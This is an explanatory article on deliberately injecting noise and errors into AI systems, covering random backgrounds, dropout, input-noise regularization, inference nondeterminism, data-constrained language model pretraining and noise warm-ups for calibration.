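# Adding randomness and errors to AI systems on purpose to make them more robust

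## What it means to add noise or errors on purpose

Noise injection means deliberately adding random disturbances to an AI system's training data, internal values, actions or surroundings. Engineers do this mainly because many AI systems are brittle, meaning that they work well under the conditions of their training but fail sharply when those conditions change a little. Fault injection is the related practice of deliberately causing hardware or software failures, either to test how a system handles them or to train it to handle them.

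A bird classifier that relies on the background is a good example of brittleness. Researchers built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land, mostly with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained an ordinary image classifier only on these matching pairs, then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. On the worst combination, it was right 33.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, because it had largely learned to tell water from land.

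They fixed this by making the background random. A small auxiliary network, trained on 287 hand-labelled images, cut the birds out of the pictures, and a second program filled the holes. During training, each bird appeared on a randomly chosen background. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to about 92%. The realism of the filling hardly mattered, as using scrambled pixels or the image's average colour instead of a purpose-built infilling model lowered accuracy by only a couple of points.

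Adding more disturbance can also make a classifier less robust. Roder and Schweighofer tried heavy generic augmentation, which blends pairs of images, pastes patches of one into another and jitters the colours. Worst-combination accuracy fell to 15.9%. They suspect that these changes strengthened the bias towards the background, but they did not establish why. One plausible reason is that blending two Waterbirds images blends the birds along with their matching backgrounds, so the background still predicts the label. To reduce the bias, the randomness has to disrupt the cue that the classifier should stop using.

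Someone has to decide which cue a model should not rely on. Backgrounds, for example, often provide useful information. *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of backgrounds in object recognition, found that more accurate models tended both to use backgrounds more and to cope better when backgrounds changed. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of dogs in various landscapes, treats reliance on the background as a problem when the background alone is enough to make a model predict an object that isn't in the picture.

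### How training produces the problem

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with some simple nonlinear steps between them. The multipliers are called weights, and training adjusts them. A classifier ends with one score per class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird" become 88% and 12%. People read the larger probability as the model's confidence in its answer.

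The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a probability of 88% gives a loss of about 0.13 and a probability of 12% gives a loss of about 2.1. The training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples, often for millions of steps.

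This procedure does not favour the true cause of a label over a feature that happens to accompany it. A toy classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds using two inputs illustrates this. The first input, shape, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second, background, is easier to see, so it has larger values, +2 for water and −2 for land. The score for "waterbird" is u × shape + v × background, the score for "landbird" stays at 0, and the weights u and v both start at zero.

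Each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, so if the backgrounds always match the birds, v grows twice as fast as u. When u reaches 1 and v reaches 2, a waterbird over water scores 1 + 4 = 5, and softmax gives "waterbird" 99.3%. A waterbird over land scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier labels it "landbird" with 95.3% confidence.

Suppose the background of every training image is now chosen by a coin flip. A training step raises the background weight v when the background matches the bird and lowers it when it doesn't. Each happens half the time, so the changes cancel on average and v stays near zero. The shape weight u keeps growing because shape still predicts the label. When u reaches 3, the model gives a waterbird about a 95% probability of being a waterbird, whatever the background.

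Random backgrounds are one form of regularization, which is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Another common form, a penalty on large weights, uses no randomness. In the toy case, that penalty would shrink u and v together and leave v twice as large as u, so the classifier would still misclassify the waterbird over land, but with less confidence.

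### Confidence and calibration

Overconfidence is a separate fault from inaccuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

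Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points, so if it gives no other answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 points. Now suppose it also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 of them are right. Confidence matches accuracy for these answers, so the ECE over all 400 drops to 5 points, even though the model is still overconfident by 20 points on the first 100.

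A low ECE does not make a model useful either. About 77% of the training images in Waterbirds show landbirds, so a program that answered "landbird" with 77% confidence for every image would have an ECE near zero on them, even though it could not tell the two kinds of bird apart. An ECE also applies only to the kind of data it was measured on. A model can be well calibrated on familiar images and badly overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind it was not trained on, like the waterbird over land in the experiment above.

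An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The change may be too faint for a person to notice. Because the attacker searches for the most damaging change, good performance under random noise is weak evidence that a model is safe against an attack.

All of these failures tend to be hard to notice. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, contrasts a server that crashes with a car's perception system that mistakes a truck for sky and keeps running. This is one reason to disturb a system on purpose before its users depend on it.

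### Where and when disturbance enters

The background swap changed inputs during training. Engineers can add noise or errors in at least six other places, and most of these have their own research community.

| Place | What engineers disturb | Usual stage | Who studies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Pixels, backgrounds, sounds, words | Training, sometimes use | Computer vision and adversarial robustness |
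| Labels | The answers that the model learns to match | Training | Calibration and uncertainty |
| Weights and activations | Numbers inside the network, as in dropout, which switches off random units | Training, sometimes use | Deep learning |
| Actions | The moves of a robot or software agent | Training | Imitation learning and reinforcement learning |
| Environment | Friction, lighting or game rules in a simulator | Training | Robotics and reinforcement learning |
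| Infrastructure | Chips, memory, servers, tools | Testing | Dependable computing, and chaos engineering, which breaks parts of running services |
| Final choice | The pick among acceptable options | Use | AI safety and decision theory |

Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes on the way from input to output. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

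The stage at which engineers add noise matters as much as the place where they add it. Noise during training changes the model's weights, but engineers can then switch it off, so the finished system may be fully predictable. Noise during testing leaves the model unchanged and helps engineers learn about it. Noise during use changes the system's answers, so the same question may get a different reply the next time, unless the system averages over many random draws or records its draw and reuses it.

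The communities are also concerned with different threats. *Robust AI* groups these into hardware failures, malicious manipulation and changes in the environment. A method that works against one may not help against another. For example, training with random backgrounds would not protect a classifier from a bit flip in its memory chip.

### Accidental nondeterminism

Some randomness in AI systems is accidental, and engineers work hard to remove it. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Normally the pick is random by design, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time.

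A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further from there.

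Rounding is the underlying reason a language model's output can vary between identical runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Many engineers had blamed the parallel cores of a graphics chip (GPU), which might finish in a different order each time. Horace He shows that this is not what happens when a language model answers, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time.

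The order of addition also varies because servers process requests in batches, and the low-level routines split up their sums according to the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no individual user can see.

He's remedy was to rewrite the routines so that they add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. But the rewritten routines were slower, taking 42 seconds for 1,000 requests in a test on a smaller model, compared with 26 for the standard software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a single request for a repeatable answer slows the other requests in its batch and cuts the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable answers by controlling the shapes of the computations, with 15 to 324% more output than He's approach.

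Image generators have the same defect. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six of them with the prompt and the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) held fixed. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced every image bit for bit. Putting the same prompt into a batch with others usually changed the image. For Emu3.5, none of 100 batched images matched the version generated alone, while HiDream-O1 was unaffected at two of its three precision settings. Most of the altered images were as good as the originals, but anyone who compares two models, or audits one for safety, may get results that depend on how busy the server was.

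Accidental noise can also spoil training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from the rewards they earn. Often one program generates the answers and another handles the learning. In He's experiment, small numerical differences between the two programs made the reward collapse partway through training. Training ran smoothly when he made the two programs agree bit for bit, and also when he corrected for the mismatch mathematically.

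So the objection is to noise of unknown size that nobody chose or can replay. With deliberate noise, an engineer picks the place and the distribution and can record the seed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for variability, and its subtitle says that deterministic inference "kills" and calls variability a heartbeat. But repeatability and variability are compatible, because a server with repeatable arithmetic can still sample its answers at random and repeat the same sample when someone needs to check it.

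### Artificial stupidity

Programmers also add errors to make a program worse. Alan Turing (1950) described this idea in the paper that proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking typed questions. Perfect arithmetic could expose the machine, so Turing wrote that it would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The program that won the first Loebner Prize, a 1991 contest modeled on the game, was programmed to make typing errors.

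Games also add errors on purpose, to give human players a chance. The chess engine Stockfish is far too strong for almost everyone, so at its reduced settings it adds randomness to its choice of move, as *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) explains. *Ailed* (2026) presents an engine with a simulated emotional state, so a setback can lead to a run of mistakes, as it can for a rattled player. Game developers sometimes use "artificial stupidity" in the opposite sense, to mean a blunder that looks obviously wrong and that they want to avoid. Game AI Pro uses the term this way.

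Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where the machine works as designed but its output is false. An arithmetic mistake deliberately programmed into a machine is an error of conclusion, meant to make the answer worse. Fault injection causes errors of functioning in order to produce a system that still reaches the right conclusion despite them.

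Near the end of the same paper, Turing recommends randomness for a reason much closer to noise injection. He writes that it is "probably wise" to put a random element in a learning machine, because learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Random guessing avoids getting stuck in a long stretch with no solutions, as a systematic search can. His example is finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This is a poor example because the only such number is 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while random guessing among the 149 candidates would take 149 tries on average. Turing's argument requires many solutions, and he thought that learning has them.

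## Dropout and noisy inputs during training

Dropout adds a random element to a learning machine, as Turing advised, though for a different purpose. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of a neural network's units, which compute the values passed from one layer to the next. This helps prevent overfitting, where a model fits accidental patterns in its training data and so does worse on new data. Adding random noise to the inputs is an older method with a similar effect, and its mathematics is simple enough to work out by hand.

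### How dropout works

Suppose a layer has four units with activations 2, 0.5, 1 and 3, and the dropout rate p is 0.5. For each training example, the program draws a new mask, a random list with a 0 for each unit it switches off (with probability p) and a 1 for each unit it keeps. If the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1, the activations become 2, 0, 0 and 3. The program divides them by 1 − p, which gives 4, 0, 0 and 6, and continues the training step as usual. The weights leading out of the switched-off units aren't adjusted for this example, since they had no effect on the output.

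Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average total that reaches the next layer unchanged. If p is 0.5, a unit with activation 2 sends 4 half the time and 0 the other half, which still averages 2. At prediction time the program uses the full network without a mask or rescaling, and each layer receives totals of about the same size as in training. Some researchers leave dropout on at this stage to estimate a model's uncertainty.

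A network with n units that can drop out contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, one for each possible mask, and they all share the same weights. Dropout trains a random sample of them and uses the full network to approximate their average. The approximation isn't exact because the nonlinear steps between layers don't preserve averages. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, tested it on handwritten digits by averaging the answers of real thinned networks. They needed about 50 masks per image to match the full network's accuracy, so the approximation loses little accuracy.

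Srivastava and colleagues used dropout to reduce what they called co-adaptation. In ordinary training, each unit adjusts to what the other units are doing. One unit may overshoot, and another may learn to cancel the overshoot. The pair does well on the training data, but on a new input the two may no longer cancel. With dropout, either unit may be missing at any step, so each has to be useful in many different combinations. The researchers compared this to sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up sets of genes and so may favour genes that work well with a random set of other genes.

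They also trained two small networks, one with dropout and one without, to reproduce images of digits through 256 hidden units, and examined what single units responded to. The two networks reproduced the digits about equally well. Single units in the ordinary network did not respond to anything recognizable, while many units in the dropout network responded to strokes, edges or spots.

Dropout lowered the error rate on images, speech and text. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network got 1.6% of the test images wrong and a dropout network got 1.35% wrong. Larger dropout networks got less than 1% wrong, but they also had a different activation function and a cap on the size of their weights, so not all of their improvement came from dropout. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, using dropout in every layer of an image network cut the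 error from about 43% to 37%. The error fell less on sorting news stories by topic, from about 31% to just under 30%. Training with dropout took two to three times as long as training without it.

Dropout's benefit depended on the amount of training data. With 100 or 500 training digits, it did not help, because the network could memorize so few examples despite the noise. The gain grew as Srivastava and colleagues added data, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem. Later language models were an extreme case, with so much text that they trained on each piece only once.

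### Why noisy inputs act as regularization

Take a linear model, whose output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. The target is t, the error is r = w·x − t, and the loss is r². Now add random noise ε to the inputs and leave the target alone. The noise on each input is independent, with mean zero and variance s². The output shifts by w·ε, so the loss becomes

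(r + w·ε)² = r² + 2r(w·ε) + (w·ε)².

On average over the noise, the middle term is zero. The last term averages to s²(w₁² + w₂² + …), because the products of noise on different inputs cancel. So

expected loss = r² + s²‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of the weight vector. Training this model on noisy inputs is the same, on average, as training it on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights.

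Suppose the model has two identical inputs and the target equals either of them. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both fit the clean data perfectly. At s² = 0.1, their penalties are 0.1 and 0.05, so training with noise favours relying on both inputs. This helps for the same reason as averaging two measurements, because independent errors partly cancel. The weights (10, −9) also fit the clean data perfectly, but their penalty is 18.1. They are an extreme case of co-adaptation, in which one input overshoots and the other cancels the excess.

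Dropout on the inputs of a linear model gives a similar formula. A masked and rescaled input has the same average as the original input and a variance of x² × p/(1 − p), so the penalty is p/(1 − p) times the sum of (wᵢxᵢ)². Suppose both inputs are 1, the target is 1, and p = 0.5. The weights (1, 0) produce an output of either 0 or 2, so the squared error is always 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) produce the right output half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5.

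The two penalties lead to different weights in the toy bird classifier, where shape is ±1 and background is ±2. Suppose it must output exactly +1 for a waterbird over water and −1 for a landbird over land. Ordinary input noise favours the smallest weights that do this, 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for background. A waterbird over land then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier still follows the background. Dropout penalizes each input's contribution instead of its weight, so it favours equal contributions, with weights of 0.5 for shape and 0.25 for background. The waterbird over land then scores exactly 0, and the classifier is undecided. That is better than a confident mistake, but the random backgrounds broke the link between background and label, and neither kind of noise does that.

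Christopher Bishop extended the argument to nonlinear networks in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Write y for the network's output and g for its gradient with respect to the inputs, which measures how steeply the output changes as each input changes. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the steepness itself changes, and tr H the sum of its diagonal entries. For small noise, the output at the noisy input is about y + g·ε + ½ε·Hε. With r = y − t, squaring and averaging as before, and keeping terms up to s², gives

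expected loss ≈ r² + s²‖g‖² + s² r tr H.

In the linear case, g is w and H is zero, which gives the earlier formula. The gradient term penalizes a network whose output changes sharply when its input changes a little, which is nearly the definition of brittleness. The curvature term is harder to interpret because r can be positive or negative, so the term can penalize or reward curvature. Bishop showed that this term vanishes near the best fit when the noise is small, because the output there equals the average target for its input and r averages to zero. The remaining gradient penalty is a form of Tikhonov regularization, a standard way of preferring smooth solutions.

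The randomness isn't essential here, because an engineer could compute the gradient penalty and add it to the loss directly. But that takes extra computation at every step, while adding noise to an input takes almost none.

### Alternating clean and noisy data

Many engineers who add noise during training start with a lot and reduce it steadily. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) instead switched it on and off repeatedly. In their main experiments, they trained on noisy images for roughly one epoch in five (an epoch is one pass over the training data) and on clean images for the rest.

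They tested two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel. Impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Because the gradient can jump when the data suddenly become noisy, they also scaled each noisy step to 40% of the typical step size in the last clean epoch. Without this scaling, the models coped better with corrupted images but made more mistakes on clean ones.

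They used two kinds of network. Convolutional networks, here WideResNet and ResNet50, slide small filters over an image, so they start from local patterns. Vision transformers, here ViT, cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to relate every patch to every other. They trained WideResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100, and continued training already trained versions of ResNet50 and ViT on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rates below are percentages averaged over five runs.

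| Network and test images | No added noise | Gaussian | Impulse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, clean | 25.7 | 24.9 | 24.8 |
| WideResNet, corrupted | 52.6 | 47.5 | 49.3 |
| ResNet50, clean | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| ResNet50, corrupted | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| ResNet50, out-of-distribution | 63.2 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| ViT, clean | 20.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| ViT, corrupted | 69.5 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| ViT, out-of-distribution | 55.9 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

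The corrupted images have 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The out-of-distribution images show ImageNet objects in altered forms, such as drawings and sculptures. Some of the improvement on corrupted images is expected because several of the corruptions are themselves noise. But when Wiemann and colleagues left those out, WideResNet's error still fell from 47.1% to 43.2% with Gaussian noise and 43.8% with impulse noise.

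The improvement on clean images is more surprising, because a fifth of the training used damaged ones. It is also small. WideResNet's gain of 0.9 points from impulse noise is less than twice its statistical uncertainty, while ResNet50's gain of 0.7 points is about three times its uncertainty. Other methods can reduce error on corrupted images much more. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image, by itself cut WideResNet's error on corrupted images from 52.6% to 36.9%. Adding the interleaved Gaussian noise lowered it to 35.3%.

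The noise schedule seemed to affect accuracy. In a separate CIFAR-100 experiment with ten clean epochs followed by five noisy ones, the researchers compared seven schedules, including steady decay, noise only at the start and noise only at the end. The alternating schedule had the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy images. When training stopped during a noisy phase, the model did better on noisy images than a model trained only on noisy images.

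They believe that the noise knocks training out of poor solutions where it would otherwise get stuck, while the clean epochs keep the model from forgetting fine detail. This is close to Turing's argument for a random element in learning. But it is an interpretation of the accuracy curves, which would also fit the simpler explanation that a model just benefits from seeing both kinds of data regularly.

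Wiemann and colleagues also conclude that impulse noise suits convolutional networks and Gaussian noise suits attention-based ones. They suggest that impulse noise stops a convolutional network from relying on a few individual pixels, while Gaussian noise blurs the faint large-scale patterns that a vision transformer tends to pick up. The ImageNet results mostly fit this conclusion, but the CIFAR-100 results fit it less well. WideResNet is convolutional, yet Gaussian noise gave it a lower error on corrupted images than impulse noise did, both alone and in combination with each of four other training methods. The study covered only three networks and two data sets, and the training procedures differed, so the architecture may not determine which noise works better.

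#### How the theory fits with Bishop's

For Gaussian noise and squared error, Wiemann and colleagues' result matches Bishop's, although the two look different because Bishop expanded the network's output and they expanded the loss. Their expansion has no gradient term, only a curvature term equal to s²/2 times the summed second derivatives of the loss. For squared error, that sum is 2‖g‖² + 2r tr H, so the curvature term is s²‖g‖² + s² r tr H. These are Bishop's two terms, and the first is the penalty on a steep output.

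Impulse noise adds a new effect because it doesn't average to zero. Let each pixel value x run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let σ be the chance that a pixel turns black or white at random. On average, the corrupted image is the original faded towards mid-grey. To first order, this changes the loss by σ(½ − x)·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The noise also adds a curvature term, which weights pixels near black or white more heavily than grey ones.

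The first-order term measures how the loss changes when a picture loses contrast. They call it "Jacobian regularization", meaning a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to the pixels, but the term can be negative, and a penalty on the size of the gradient can't be. Their proof shows that a large gradient allows the term to be large, but not that training pushes the gradient down. The expansions also assume small disturbances, so the formulas are a reasonable guide to mild noise. For heavy noise, the only evidence is from the experiments, some of which corrupted 65% of the pixels.

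#### Too much noise, or the wrong kind

Adding noise in every training epoch raised WideResNet's error on clean images from 25.7% to 43.4% with Gaussian noise and 42.0% with impulse noise. This is underfitting, in which a model fails to learn patterns that are in the data. Impulse noise in every epoch also raised the model's error on corrupted images, from 52.6% to 56.0%. Gaussian noise in every second epoch lowered that error to 42.3%, but raised the error on clean images by 2.6 points. An engineer therefore has to decide how much accuracy on clean images to give up for robustness.

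Robustness to one kind of damage also carries over unevenly to others. When the ViT trained with interleaved Gaussian noise, its error fell by about 5 points on images with Gaussian or impulse noise, but by only 2 to 3 points on blurred ones. Results were more mixed for a ViT that already used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method for finding weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss. Adding interleaved impulse noise cut its error from 72.2% to 69.9% on images with Gaussian noise, and from 78.2% to 74.2% on images blurred as if through frosted glass. But its error rose from 52.7% to 55.3% on coarsely pixelated images, and from 64.8% to 66.0% on foggy ones. Carry-over matters less when engineers know what noise a system will face, as when they train a network for a chip whose arithmetic is slightly random.

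These models were trained with added noise but made predictions without it. A separate method, which has its own guarantees, also adds noise at prediction time and takes a vote over many noisy copies.

### Dropout in language models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token in a large body of text. For years developers had so much text that one pass over it was enough, and dropout became rarer over the same period. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and then to the LLaMA models of 2023, whose developers reported no dropout.

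Researchers tested whether leaving out dropout was right by pretraining models with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They used BERT, which fills in masked words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters (weights). Models without dropout were better at predicting held-out text, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and answering questions, and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, which earlier work had recommended to prevent underfitting, was also worse than not using it.

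If dropout mainly reduces overfitting, it should help little when a model trains on its data only once. In a single pass, every batch of text is new to the model, so it can't lower its loss by recognizing passages it has memorized. Dropout still makes each update noisier, but there is little overfitting for it to prevent.

Liu and colleagues also found that dropout can make facts stored in BERT harder to edit. When they tried to overwrite individual facts, one of two editing methods succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, while the other worked equally well on both. They suggest that dropout leads a network to keep several independent copies of a fact, all of which an editor then has to change. If so, the same spreading of reliance that protects a linear model from noise makes BERT harder to correct.

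#### Repeated passes

Text is becoming scarce compared with computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers can train on the same text several times in response, but this makes overfitting a problem again.

Repeating training text a few times does little harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text, using the same amount of computation. On a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter (counting repeats), and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed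 body of text, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar turning point in small models, after roughly 9 to 14 passes.

Dropout helps when a model repeats its training data so many times that its accuracy suffers. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a model called T5 either once on about 34 billion tokens or 256 times on about 134 million, using the same total computation. Its accuracy at predicting masked tokens was 64.6% in the first case and 61.7% in the second. They tried several common regularization methods to reduce this gap, and only dropout clearly worked. They could also add dropout after the first few passes, so that the model learned quickly at the start. For very large models, they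 had to search again for the right dropout rate.

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on six tests was 46.8% without dropout and 51.3% with a dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. Nearly half of this gain came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. A rate of 0.3 also worked well, but 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers kept the loss on held-out text from rising but barely improved the test scores.

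The model without dropout was a weak baseline. Its loss on held-out text began to rise at around step 10,000, or roughly the 28th pass through the training data, so most of its 120 passes made its predictions worse. Its weight decay, the usual non-random penalty on large weights, was also only 0.1. Raising it to 0.5 increased the average accuracy to nearly 50%, an improvement about 70% as large as the one from dropout.

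#### Noise in the text itself

Engineers can also disturb the text that a model reads while still training it to predict the original text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters repeatedly on only 75 million tokens. Without noise, its loss on held-out text reached a low of 4.015 at the 16th pass and then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones reduced the lowest loss to 3.841, at the 28th pass. This means the model gave the correct next token about 19% more probability, as a geometric average. With 5% of tokens replaced, the lowest loss was 3.912.

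Replacing 15% of the tokens with a mask symbol worked less well than replacing tokens with random ones; the lowest loss with masking was 3.910. The researchers' explanation is that a mask symbol marks where something is missing, whereas with wrong words the model has to judge from context which words to trust. The lowest loss overall, 3.805, came from combining random replacement at a low rate with predicting some text backwards and sometimes predicting a token further ahead.

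These gains may also come partly from a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033. Kim and colleagues found that a model of the same size, trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens, did best with 0.8, and that larger models needed 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of weight decay and noise. They trained models on repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens of web text. For a model with 257 million parameters, strong weight decay and retuned training settings cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then kept the strong weight decay and added noise. At each step, the model predicted the next token both from the clean text and from a copy with randomly masked tokens, and training minimized a weighted sum of the two losses.

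The noise still helped, but much less. It lowered the loss by about 0.006 in the smallest model, which has 72 million parameters, and by about 0.03 (from 3.347 to 3.317) in one with 1.4 billion. The improvement appeared in all five paired runs at each size, so it is unlikely to be chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much original text. Each training step takes two passes through the network instead of one, so the method makes sense only for a developer limited more by text than by computing power.

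BPE-dropout, a milder disturbance, gave a similar pattern. Language models normally split a given word into tokens the same way every time, but BPE-dropout varies the split at random. Chai and Xiong found that it helped only when the model trained on the same text many times. So the benefit of noise for language models depends on how far training continues past the point of overfitting and how much weight decay has already reduced the overfitting. None of these experiments compared dropout with weight decay after fully tuning both, and the models were small by 2026 standards.

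If a developer has computing power to spare, averaging the predictions of several randomly varied models works better. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of their data. Averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than the best the researchers projected for a single model of unlimited size. For a large group, the best members were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than the best single model, so each was more overfitted. Averaging works here because the members overfit in different ways. Dropout approximates this kind of average inside one network, with much less computation. The researchers also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement.

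## Reducing overconfidence with random noise and altered labels

A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, trained networks on pure noise before giving them any real images, and the networks were less overconfident afterwards. To reduce overconfidence, other researchers give a network wrong labels on purpose, or switch off some of its units at random while it makes predictions. An alternative to all of these methods is temperature scaling, which uses no noise and fits a single number.

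### Warming up on noise

A network can be overconfident before it has learned anything. Its weights start as random numbers, so its scores for ten classes differ by chance, and softmax can turn these differences into a strong preference for one class. Its accuracy is about 10%, but its confidence is higher. *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) proposes correcting this with a short warm-up before normal training. The idea was inspired by the developing brain, where neurons fire spontaneously before birth. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026.

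In the warm-up, each input is a list of 3,072 random numbers drawn from a bell curve, as many numbers as in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each label is chosen at random from ten equally likely classes, regardless of the input. The program draws new inputs and labels at every step, so the network can't lower its loss by memorizing them and can only learn how often each label occurs.

Suppose the network gives the ten classes probabilities p₁ to p₁₀. Each label comes up one time in ten, so the average loss is

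−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₁₀)/10.

The probabilities must add up to 1, and lowering one of two equal probabilities adds more to the average loss than raising the other by the same amount removes, so the average loss is lowest when they are all equal. At 10% each, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. A network that gives one class 91% and each of the others 1% has an average loss of 4.15, because nine times in ten the label is a class to which it gave only 1%. Training therefore pushes every probability towards 10%. During the warm-up on noise, the networks' confidence also fell to near 10% on photographs they had never trained on.

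Cheon and Paik then trained the networks normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. They varied the depth from two to six layers and the number of training images from 500 to 32,000. For each condition, they compared ten networks with the warm-up and ten without.

Without the warm-up, most networks were overconfident, especially deep ones trained on few images. The warm-up lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in every condition and helped most in those cases. With six layers and 4,000 images, average confidence no longer differed detectably from accuracy, and accuracy also rose. Higher accuracy alone would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so Cheon and Paik also compared networks at points in training where they were equally accurate. The warmed-up networks still had a lower ECE. The preprint supports these findings with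 charts and significance tests, which are better evidence that the improvement is real than of its size.

The researchers also tested the networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A network trained on animals and vehicles has no right answer for a house number, so its ideal confidence is 10%. The warmed-up networks came closer to this than the others. Their confidence also separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%. Ordinary networks can already do fairly well. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2022), the plain confidence of a standard network scored 86.3% on the same pair of data sets.

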